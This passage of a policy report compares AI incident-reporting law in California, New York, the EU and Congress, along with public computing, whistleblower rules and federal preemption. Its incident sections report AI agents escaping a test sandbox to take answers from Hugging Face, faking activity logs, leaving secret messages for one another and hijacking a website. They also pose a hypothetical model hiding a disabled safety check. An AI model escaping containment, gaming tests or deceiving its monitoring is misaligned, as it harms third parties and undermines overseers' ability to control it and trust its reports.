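Only the last, which covers deception, can apply before anyone is harmed. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

According to the San Francisco Public Press, the July draft's theft category covered theft or tampering that could lead to safety risks, until a small change on 5 September 2025 added the requirement of injury or death. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the narrowing of incident categories among the concessions to opponents, so this counts as effective opposition, though it is much harder to tell which opponents were responsible. Senator Wiener's communications director told the newspaper that the late amendments came from discussions with the governor's office,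 technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When reporters asked who had made individual edits, Wiener's office said it was unable to answer.

New York then adopted California's definition in its 2026 amendment. Arnold and Llerena report that California, New York and Illinois now define a critical safety incident the same way.

### When the clock starts and how long it runs

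| Text | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | The developer learns of the incident | 72 hours |
| SB 53, as signed | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| RAISE, June 2025 | The developer learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | 72 hours |
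| RAISE, as amended | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | The provider becomes aware that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU code gives signatories two days to file an initial report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

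When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. The amended New York entry follows Governor Hochul's approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote. Suppose a developer's monitoring flags odd behaviour on 1 June, and its investigators conclude on 20 June that a model had been deceiving them. New York's 72 hours would end on 23 June. If a court decided that the developer had "discovered" the incident on 1 June, California's 15 days would have ended a week earlier, on 16 June. A drafter who wants early reports should start the period at reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, as the first version of RAISE did.

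SB 53's 24-hour rule applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk to life, but three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have already happened. Suppose a developer learns that thieves have taken its model's weights and plan to use them against a hospital that night. The theft is not a critical safety incident until someone is hurt, so the 24-hour rule does not apply, though any sensible company would call the police anyway. A drafter could close this gap by making imminent danger its own category of incident.

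The main objection to short deadlines is that they distract the people dealing with the emergency. In the first three days, the engineers who understand the model best are trying to find out what it did and stop it from doing more, and they would also have to explain it to the state. This is presumably part of why Anthropic requested 15 days in 2024. Arnold and Llerena partly agree. They think a few severe incidents need a rapid response from law enforcement, but many others could wait while the company concentrates on limiting the damage.

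The reply is that the rule is meant to give early warning. An official who hears about a theft two weeks later can study it but can do little to contain it or alert the next target.

The objection is fairly weak against the report SB 53 requires, which consists of the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer could write that in an hour and is allowed to amend it later. Deciding whether the event qualifies could take much longer, especially in the deception category, but that burden comes from the definition. The objection has more force against a detailed report. Where fast reporting would get in the way, Arnold and Llerena suggest a bare notice first and a full account once the incident is over, which resembles the EU's staged approach.

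### Three cases under each definition

In the first case below, thieves copy a frontier model's weights, but nobody has been hurt. In the second, a model doing ordinary work inside the company edits its activity logs to hide that it switched off a safety check. The third is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

| Text | Stolen weights, no injury | Model deceives its monitoring | Hugging Face attack |
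|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Reportable | Probably reportable | Probably reportable |
| RAISE, June 2025 | Reportable | Probably reportable | Probably reportable |
| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | Not reportable | Depends on the risk it demonstrates | Unclear, though California says no |
| EU code | Reportable within five days | Probably not, without further harm | Probably reportable as a cybersecurity breach |

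Most surprisingly, SB 53 does not require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights unless the theft leads to an injury, which the developer might never hear about. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, told the San Francisco Public Press that such a theft should be "a huge, huge red flag" because it makes the whole model insecure. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, explained that someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards.

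Whether the log-tampering case must be reported depends on how much risk the deception demonstrates. Hiding one disabled check during a routine coding job may not suggest that mass casualties are more likely. The argument for reporting would be much stronger if the model had disabled the check to copy its own weights to an outside server. Under the older definitions, a developer could point to the failed control without having to decide whether the model had really "deceived" anyone.

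### The Hugging Face attack

The attack began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally block hacking. AI agents running on the models escaped the test environment through an unknown flaw, apparently to get the test answers from Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

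Nobody was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that each of its elements was uncertain. The agents might have been deceiving OpenAI or just using every available means to finish the task.

Later evidence made the first element easier to satisfy. According to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring.

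The second element is the exclusion for evaluations. It covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably does not apply, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of test.

The remaining element is whether the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, and a court could reasonably decide either way. The limited harm weighs against finding such a risk, as does the fact that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for harm to some extent. But about 700 agents took part in a real cyberattack that no human had ordered, and SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one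 of the routes to catastrophe.

California's officials considered the attack not reportable. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of a legislative hearing on 10 August, records Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services saying that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". His statement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he was answering Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had described the threshold as 50 deaths or injuries or a billion dollars in damage, and neither mentioned deception in that exchange. METR did not publish its findings until about two weeks later. The office told Mission Local in September that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but does not explain why this one fell outside the law.

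At the hearing, OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, said that "loss of control" had both technical and legal meanings and that he could not give a categorical legal classification while the investigation continued.

No public record shows that OpenAI or anyone else has filed an incident report under SB 53. When Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the state's reporting portal had received any, he didn't say yes or no, but replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and on sharing information. He had earlier told the committee that the recent incidents had come to light through voluntary disclosure. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that is not the same as filing a report.

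Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, since an incident could qualify for reporting in several ways. He is probably right, because the agents acted autonomously and the controls meant to contain them failed. It is less clear whether the attack "increased" the risk of a critical harm or only revealed it.

Two other groups of incidents are easier to classify under SB 53. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the same hearing that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests connected to the internet by mistake. By her account, the models believed they were still inside the exercise. If so, they were not deceiving their developer, and since she mentioned no injuries, the incidents do not seem to fit any of the four categories. Mission Local also reports, citing Reuters, that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May, and that SB 53 did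 not cover that incident either.

### Why the definition matters more than the deadline

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July would have met any of the American deadlines if the clock started when the company realised its own models were behind the attack. If that was on 20 July, for example, a 72-hour report would have been due on 23 July and a 15-day report on 4 August.

A broader definition might have made more difference. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour from its agents in the weeks before the attack, and Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. SB 53 gave OpenAI little reason to consider whether this activity showed an increased risk. Under a rule based on increased risk, the state might have received a report before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI could have argued that the activity did not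 yet show such a risk, and an official with only a short report might not have understood why the activity mattered.

Stolen weights are a clearer example. Suppose a developer discovers on 2 March that thieves have taken its model's weights. On 1 June someone uses the stolen model in an attack that injures a bystander, and on 10 June the developer learns that the attack involved its model.

| Definition and deadline | Report due |
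|---|---|
| Increased risk, 72 hours | 5 March |
| Increased risk, 15 days | 17 March |
| Actual injury, 72 hours | 13 June |
| Actual injury, 15 days | 25 June |

Changing the definition moves the report by 100 days, compared with 12 for changing the deadline. If nobody is injured, or the developer never learns of the connection, the narrower definition triggers no report.

New York's negotiations ended with a short deadline of 72 hours and a narrow definition of a reportable incident. Berman and Oberfield report that strong efforts to extend the deadline to 15 days failed, but that the industry had more success in limiting the rule to "more egregious acts". Hochul's approval message and press release both mentioned the 72 hours. New York's rule is stricter than California's for incidents that qualify, but a developer whose weights have been stolen has no more to report in New York than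 in California.

Outside analysts also paid more attention to the deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum listed the loss of the "strict 72-hour reporting window" among the main differences between SB 1047 and SB 53, but not the new injury requirement. The San Francisco Public Press was an exception, and put the change on stolen weights first among the law's weaknesses.

The deadline would matter more if legislators restored the older definition, which made a theft reportable on the day the developer discovered it. A 15-day limit would then give the thief up to 15 days before the developer had to tell the state.

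### Who may read a report

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports through a confidential portal. The portal is open to the public as well as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A victim such as Hugging Face could use it, though Hugging Face did not know for the first few days whose models had attacked it. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

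The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack allows the office or the Attorney General to pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The provision does not list other developers or companies that might be the next target as recipients, and it does not cover the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. Arnold and Llerena find limits of this kind confusing, because unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security.

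Confidentiality is useful because a report might describe a security hole that the developer has not yet fixed, and because companies are likely to write more frankly if they do not expect publication. But publicity helped uncover other incidents over the summer. Guru told the hearing that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test logs, which is how it found its three incidents. A confidential report to the state would not have had that effect unless officials had warned other developers. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to alert vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public.

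The public will instead get a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first due date as 1 January 2027. Anonymity will be difficult to preserve because the law covered only five Bay Area companies when Newsom signed it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. If the report describes an incident in any detail, readers may be able to guess the company, so the office may prefer to say very little.

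### Proposals for a wider rule

The amendment to SB 53 that OpenAI requested in August would cover the Hugging Face attack but not much else. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would have to watch for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. An agent that took over a website without reaching any confidential data might not qualify, because the conduct must meet both conditions. Stolen weights or tampering confined to the developer's own systems would not qualify either. The quoted wording also requires developers to monitor for these incidents but not to report them, so a drafter would need to add a reporting requirement.

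Arnold and Llerena would go much further. They want reports on unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security, even if no one has been harmed. They also want agencies to have authority to refine the list and to investigate. SB 53's short statement would not cover what experts asked in July, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

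A very broad rule could produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every attempt counted as deception, officials would receive far more reports than they could read and might miss the important ones. This is the best argument for some test of seriousness, though it does not justify requiring an injury before a developer reports stolen weights. A drafter could require prompt notice of a few easily recognised events, such as the theft of weights or a model's unauthorised entry into another company's systems, and leave routine cheating to periodic summaries. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could anonymise and aggregate some reports, so that a company does not suffer for looking hard for problems.

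Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They describe how to sort that information as one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk.

The FRONTIER Act in Congress already includes incident reporting. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Representative Trahan's reworked version would expand it. The definition that determines whether the new version would cover incidents without injuries was still in draft at the end of November. The business group Leadership Now Project also called for mandatory reporting that month.

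A new House group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, plans to help assess the causes of incidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond. It would rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. Like California's officials in August, it would depend largely on what companies chose to tell it.

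## Adding public computing, whistleblower protection and other provisions

Four provisions of SB 1047 had less to do with how developers manage catastrophic risk: a public computing cluster, protection for whistleblowers, uniform prices for computing and models, and identity checks on large cloud customers. The first two are now part of SB 53. Legislators deleted the pricing provision in August 2024, and the identity checks stayed in the bill until the veto.

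Sponsors may add such provisions to attract groups that would otherwise ignore a bill, but the provisions can also attract opponents. In July 2024 Anthropic blamed the broad opposition to SB 1047 "in large part" on provisions outside the bill's core safety measures. It was referring to early enforcement and the proposed new agency, as well as the rules on pricing and customer checks and some of the whistleblower rules.

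### The plan for CalCompute

CalCompute is a planned public cloud computing cluster for researchers and start-ups that cannot afford much computing of their own. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI says in Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) that even the best-resourced universities typically have only a few hundred advanced chips, while the largest companies have hundreds of thousands. Training a model at the 10^26 threshold would take almost 16 years on 500 of the chips from the earlier example.

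Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gave Marketplace a reason for public computing that was more closely related to the rest of the bill. She said companies may know about dangers in their models and keep quiet because publishing could invite regulation or lawsuits. Her group built its own models from scratch to study how to stop a model from giving bioweapon instructions. A public cluster would let more outsiders do such work, though a cluster of realistic size would be better suited to experiments on smaller models than to training a rival to the largest ones.

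As of June 2024, SB 1047 assigned the public computing project to California's Department of Technology, which would have hired consultants to plan it. Senator Wiener had already promised the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that he would move the project to the state's university system, and in August he reassigned it to the University of California (UC). Calvin listed this change among the concessions to open-source developers.

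SB 53 assigns the planning of CalCompute, a public computing cluster, to a consortium of 14 unpaid members. The Secretary of Government Operations appoints eight of them, four from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. The consortium must make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California. By 1 January 2027, it must report on costs, governance and who may use the cluster, and recommend ways to give priority to the existing public workforce. It dissolves after submitting the report.

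### Whether CalCompute built a coalition

Supporters of the two California bills sometimes cited public computing. One letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025 called CalCompute a "groundbreaking effort" that would help universities and start-ups. A year earlier, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, praised the bill for levelling the playing field for academics and start-ups, which may refer to CalCompute or to uniform pricing. Anthropic's letter endorsing SB 53 listed five things the bill would do and omitted CalCompute.

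The University of California (UC) is the supporter most likely to have been won over by the public computing provision. It was not listed as a supporter of SB 1047 in June 2024, when that bill still assigned the computing cluster to the Department of Technology, but it supported SB 53, which names UC as the preferred host. The committee's analyses do not quote UC's reasons.

The evidence on labour is weaker. SEIU California, a large union body, supported SB 1047 before the plan had any labour seats, so the seats cannot explain its support. The California Federation of Labor Unions joined SB 53's supporters between July and September 2025, but the seats were already in the bill by July. The seats may have helped persuade the federation, or it may have joined because of the whistleblower protections or for another reason.

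CalCompute may have mattered more earlier. In July 2025 the bill's official subject was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", which suggests that these provisions were prominent in earlier versions. The Senate voted 37 to 0 before the July amendments, so some senators may have been voting largely for public computing and whistleblower protection.

No opponent seems to have softened because of CalCompute. Four trade groups that had opposed SB 1047 outright, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, offered in 2025 to drop their opposition to SB 53 in return for amendments. Both bills contained CalCompute, so it cannot explain the change. SB 53's focus on transparency, which the Chamber's coalition welcomed, is a better explanation. In the letters that the committee quoted, opponents did not mention CalCompute.

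### What states have funded and built

The CalCompute section of SB 53 takes effect only if the Legislature funds it. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, reported that the Legislature had not funded it and that the consortium had no members. Funding could still have come with the budget year that began on 1 July, but a consortium appointed that month would have had only six months to write its report, which under the law is meant to come before the cluster. A drafter could avoid this problem by counting the deadline from the date of funding.

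California's public colleges and universities have meanwhile been building or considering their own AI systems, mostly to replace commercial chatbots rather than to support independent safety research. CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that the community colleges want $21 million from the state next year for an independent AI network. In late November, UC was considering something similar but had made no formal proposal, and it had just announced another deal with OpenAI to give students ChatGPT. UC San Diego already runs its own AI platform, and Cal Poly San Luis Obispo announced a campus AI data centre in November.

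New York kept its public computing programme, Empire AI, out of the RAISE Act, which passed both houses without a computing programme. Empire AI was already under way by July 2025, according to the letter praising CalCompute, while RAISE was still waiting for Governor Hochul's decision. Researchers' access to the computers therefore did not depend on the bill.

Utah's frontier bill died in March 2026, but in July the University of Utah switched on Redtail, a supercomputer for AI research. Utah News Dispatch's *University of Utah’s ‘AI supercomputer’ debuts among fastest systems in the world* (2026) puts the cost at about $50 million, of which the legislature paid $15 million. At the illustrative rental price used earlier, $50 million would pay for one training run of model A, which is well below California's threshold. This gives some idea of how much a state would have to spend to work at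 the frontier.

The federal government also has a public computing programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. It has supported more than 800 research projects since January 2024, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. The San Diego Supercomputer Center, part of UC San Diego, will lead its new operations centre. The programme's future is also uncertain because Congress has not made it permanent, but it has at least given researchers some computing.

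### How contractors lost whistleblower protection

Whistleblower protection stops employers from silencing or punishing people who report wrongdoing. It matters more under a disclosure law than under most others, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has done what it said in its disclosures. Committee staff opened their June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who warned that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

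At that point Wiener had promised to work on expanding the protections. A month later Anthropic asked legislators to narrow them to reports of false statements about a safety plan or failures to follow it. It also wanted to remove every requirement on contractors and subcontractors, which it said could affect anyone from data labellers to food vendors. Legislators partly agreed in August. Contractors would no longer have needed their own whistleblowing programmes, because they could use the developer's.

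The July 2025 version of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees. The Chamber's coalition objected to including contractors in the definition of "employee", because this might cause disputes about who counts as an employee under other laws. It suggested the term "covered person", which could include both groups. In September, legislators removed the protection for contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the concessions to opponents, so the objection counts as effective opposition, although the concession went further than the coalition's quoted request.

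SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The bill had a limit to safety staff before September, since the coalition's July letter mentioned one, but the coalition complained that it could include anyone who tested models or worked on trust and safety. Legislators also raised the standard for reporting a danger. In July an employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk, but the final law requires a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from such a risk.

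The trade groups still objected in September that California already protected whistleblowers and did not need special rules for one industry. They were partly right. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, and SB 53 made it unlawful for a large developer to depart from its own framework. But the general rule does not protect an employee who reports dangerous conduct that breaks no law, the gap that Governor Newsom's expert group had identified.

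The table applies both laws to the company that skipped its promised biology test, and to a second case in which a model has a dangerous capability but the company has broken no rule.

| Who reports to the Attorney General | Skipped test | Danger without a broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who assesses catastrophic risk | Protected by SB 53 and the Labor Code | Protected by SB 53 if the danger is specific and substantial |
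| Employee in another job | Protected by the Labor Code | Probably not protected |
| Outside biologist on contract | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

Dropping contractors from whistleblower protection therefore matters more than limiting it to safety staff, at least for reports of broken promises. Committee staff noted that the final bill does not protect outside auditors or red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave. They are among the people most likely to notice a missing test, and they may depend on the developer for their next contract.

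Large developers must also give their safety staff a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company and provide monthly updates on any investigation. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of the reports received, without identifying anyone.

New York's whistleblower protection is harder to trace. The California committee wrote in 2025 that the RAISE Act protected employees and contractors, with fines of $10,000 per violation. But it cited an earlier print of the bill, and in July it also said RAISE included an audit requirement that legislators had already dropped. Its description is therefore poor evidence that the whistleblower clause was in the version both houses passed or in the amended law.

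New York needs a special whistleblower clause less than California does. Since 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has protected individual independent contractors as well as employees, and it covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no law has been broken. An outside biologist working for a developer in New York may therefore have better protection than one in California, with or without a clause in RAISE.

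### Uniform pricing and customer checks

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 required developers that sold access to a covered model, and companies that rented out large computing clusters, to publish a uniform price schedule. Prices could vary with quality and quantity, so bulk discounts were allowed, but private deals for favoured customers probably were not. Cluster operators could offer free or discounted computing to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers.

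The rule seems meant to protect start-ups from companies that might favour their partners. But its exemption did not mention start-ups, which often rely on free credits from cloud companies. A cloud company might have had to offer the same credits to everyone or stop offering them. This may be one of the "unintended consequences" that Calvin gave as the reason for removing the rule. Anthropic had also warned about effects on the market and pointed out that prices had nothing to do with preventing catastrophes. None of the supporters' letters quoted in June mentions the rule by name, so the sponsors had little reason to defend it.

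The identity checks had a clearer safety purpose, because they could have revealed a developer that had not told anyone about its model. When a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the cloud company had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for. The cloud company then had to assess whether the customer planned to train such a model, and keep the records for seven years in case the state asked for them.

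Anthropic wanted the checks removed, arguing that they duplicated "existing federal requirements" and fell outside developer safety. The first claim was overstated, because the US Commerce Department had proposed rules in January 2024 for identifying foreign customers of American cloud companies but had not made them final. The second was correct but not decisive, since a law about developers may need information from others.

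In his veto message, Newsom did not criticise SB 1047's checks on cloud customers, so there is little evidence that SB 53 left them out because of opposition. SB 53 regulates developers but not cloud companies. This spared Wiener a potential group of opponents, but it also gave up a way to find developers that do not come forward.

### Opponents and supporters gained

Most of the opposition to the added provisions concerned duties on businesses other than frontier developers, such as contractors and cloud companies. CalCompute imposed no such duties. Its cost would fall on the state budget, which helps explain why the trade groups ignored it and why legislators could approve it without providing any money.

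A narrower form of whistleblower protection did bring some support. In 2025 Anthropic cited "clear whistleblower protections" among its reasons for backing SB 53, including protection for reports of substantial dangers to the public. A year earlier it had wanted to protect only reports about false statements and broken plans. Excluding contractors from the protections met its other main request. But the bill also had much lighter safety duties, so the whistleblower clause may have made little difference to Anthropic's decision.

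The main trade groups kept opposing SB 1047 after legislators deleted its uniform pricing provision. Their quoted objections in June 2024 concerned liability, compute thresholds and shutdown, not prices or customer checks. Anthropic's explanation for the opposition is therefore better supported for early enforcement than for the smaller provisions that Anthropic grouped with it.

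## Deciding whether a federal law overrides state laws

Congress could undo much of what the states have enacted. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. Lawyers call both effects preemption. In the dispute over preemption, technology companies and the White House wanted the provision, and the effective opposition came from state legislators, state attorneys general, and safety and consumer groups.

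Congress has four main options:

- With no preemption clause, state laws stay in force unless a company cannot obey both a state and a federal rule, or the state rule obstructs the federal one.
- A temporary freeze stops states from enforcing or passing certain laws for a set number of years.
- A full national standard permanently replaces state duties, including stricter ones. Critics call this a ceiling.
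- A federal floor sets a minimum, and states may go further.

### The moratorium and the executive order

The first attempt to override state AI laws would have put no federal safety rules in their place. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the opponents. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

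The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed with Ted Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, but she backed out of the deal the day before the vote. Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, then voted to remove it. Even so, this is one of the clearest cases of effective opposition in the debate, because many groups had objected on the record, the Senate deleted the provision completely, and no other explanation fits better.

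A second attempt, attached to the yearly defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In November 2025 President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order also barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money.

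A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so this order relied on lawsuits and funding. It did not stop New York from enacting the RAISE Act that month or Illinois from passing SB 315 in May, though White House pressure probably helped stop Utah's HB 286.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". PYMNTS, citing another news report, says officials and House Republican leaders discussed how to add preemption to a package of online safety bills. They considered adding a bill against unauthorised deepfakes, a priority of Blackburn's, to win her support.

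### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a more open bargain in a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered federal safety duties in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would have kept their general laws and their authority over a model once it was deployed (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

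Trahan's office said the laws preempted by the draft would have included a California law on publishing summaries of training data and part of another on watermarking AI content, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Her office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards.

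The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, two technology trade groups, supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the consumer group Public Citizen opposed it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed federal preemption. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Some conservatives also objected to preemption. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

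Brad Carson, the president of ARI, complained that the draft turned a floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (both quoted by Roll Call). Steinhauser's criterion is useful for judging the later versions.

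Saxena reports that the draft's sponsors split it up because, as a single bill, it might have gone to eight House committees. They introduced the frontier safety rules as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. According to a release from Trahan's office, reproduced by Capitol Releases, they spent seven weeks reworking the text after feedback and narrowed its preemption of state laws. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June preemption clause, supported the July bill. The timing and the group's change of position both suggest that opposition was effective, although only in part. The July clause covers a narrower range of subjects but has no end date, whereas the June freeze would have ended after three years.

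### What the FRONTIER Act requires

The bill places developers in three tiers, and each higher tier also has the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | A published framework that meets federal minimum requirements; yearly compliance audits; registration; confidential reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
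| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with a report at least every six months |

The spending test partly fixes a weakness in the state laws, under which a rich laboratory with few customers counts as small. A company with $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in development spending over three years would count as large under this bill, but not under the California or New York laws. A company with the same spending but almost no revenue would still escape the bill's heavier duties.

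The bill is also stricter on incidents than the state laws are. A developer would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The 72 hours would start once the developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day, so publishing a framework 40 days late could lead to a $40 million fine.

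The outside organisation would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles a government-set safety standard, but a developer would not automatically break the law by falling short. It would have to explain how it was responding to the recommended corrections, and could be fined if it did not. The Under Secretary of Commerce who administers the act could write rules making some corrections compulsory. An imminent risk could lead to an emergency order.

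In other respects the bill is milder. The Under Secretary could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them, as Anthropic wanted in California in 2024. The bill omits the June draft's whistleblower protections. Its ban on false statements covers only knowing falsehoods in the report on a new model, while California's also covers other public statements about catastrophic risk.

### Reading Section 9(b)

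Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement "that imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The word "new" is hard to interpret, and the US House of Representatives text does not define it.

If the wording means "enacted after this act", the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois would survive. If it means "beyond what this act requires", a state could enforce a duty identical to the federal one but not a stricter one. It might also mean any duty created specifically for AI developers, in which case all three state laws would lose their main provisions. The sponsors probably did not intend the first meaning, because Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause "is aimed at" those three laws. But a court would start with the text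 and need not follow a summary. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming the state laws it wants to displace, or by barring duties "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, a phrase it has used in other statutes.

Critics of the clause seldom mention that it does not list a general duty of care, a ban on risky releases, a shutdown capability or whistleblower protection. California might therefore lose the power to require a public safety framework but keep the power to revive the core of SB 1047. Companies would surely argue that such a law obstructed the federal scheme, so its survival would be uncertain. The bill expressly preserves generally applicable laws, rules on the use of AI, protections for minors and state procurement rules. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue because it relies on generally applicable law.

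The clause is also too broad in one respect. The federal duties apply only to developers above 10^26 operations, but the incident-reporting part of Section 9 refers to "an AI model" of any size. A state therefore could not require the developer of model A, from the earlier examples, to report a theft of its weights, even though the federal bill would not require a report either. The other two areas are probably limited to frontier models, because they use the term "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines by reference to those models.

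Section 9 also has no delayed start. Suppose the bill became law on 1 June 2027 and a court read "new" to include existing state laws. States would have to stop enforcing their framework rules that day, but the federal duty to publish a framework would not begin until June 2028. The government would have until 28 November 2027 to set up its incident reporting system. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill "a step in the right direction", asked the sponsors not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements were ready (Capitol Releases). The sponsors could do this by starting preemption in each area on the same day as the matching federal duty.

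### Trahan's federal floor

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that converts Section 9(b) to what she calls "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal bill would survive. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that her version would introduce disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. By the end of November she had not published the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

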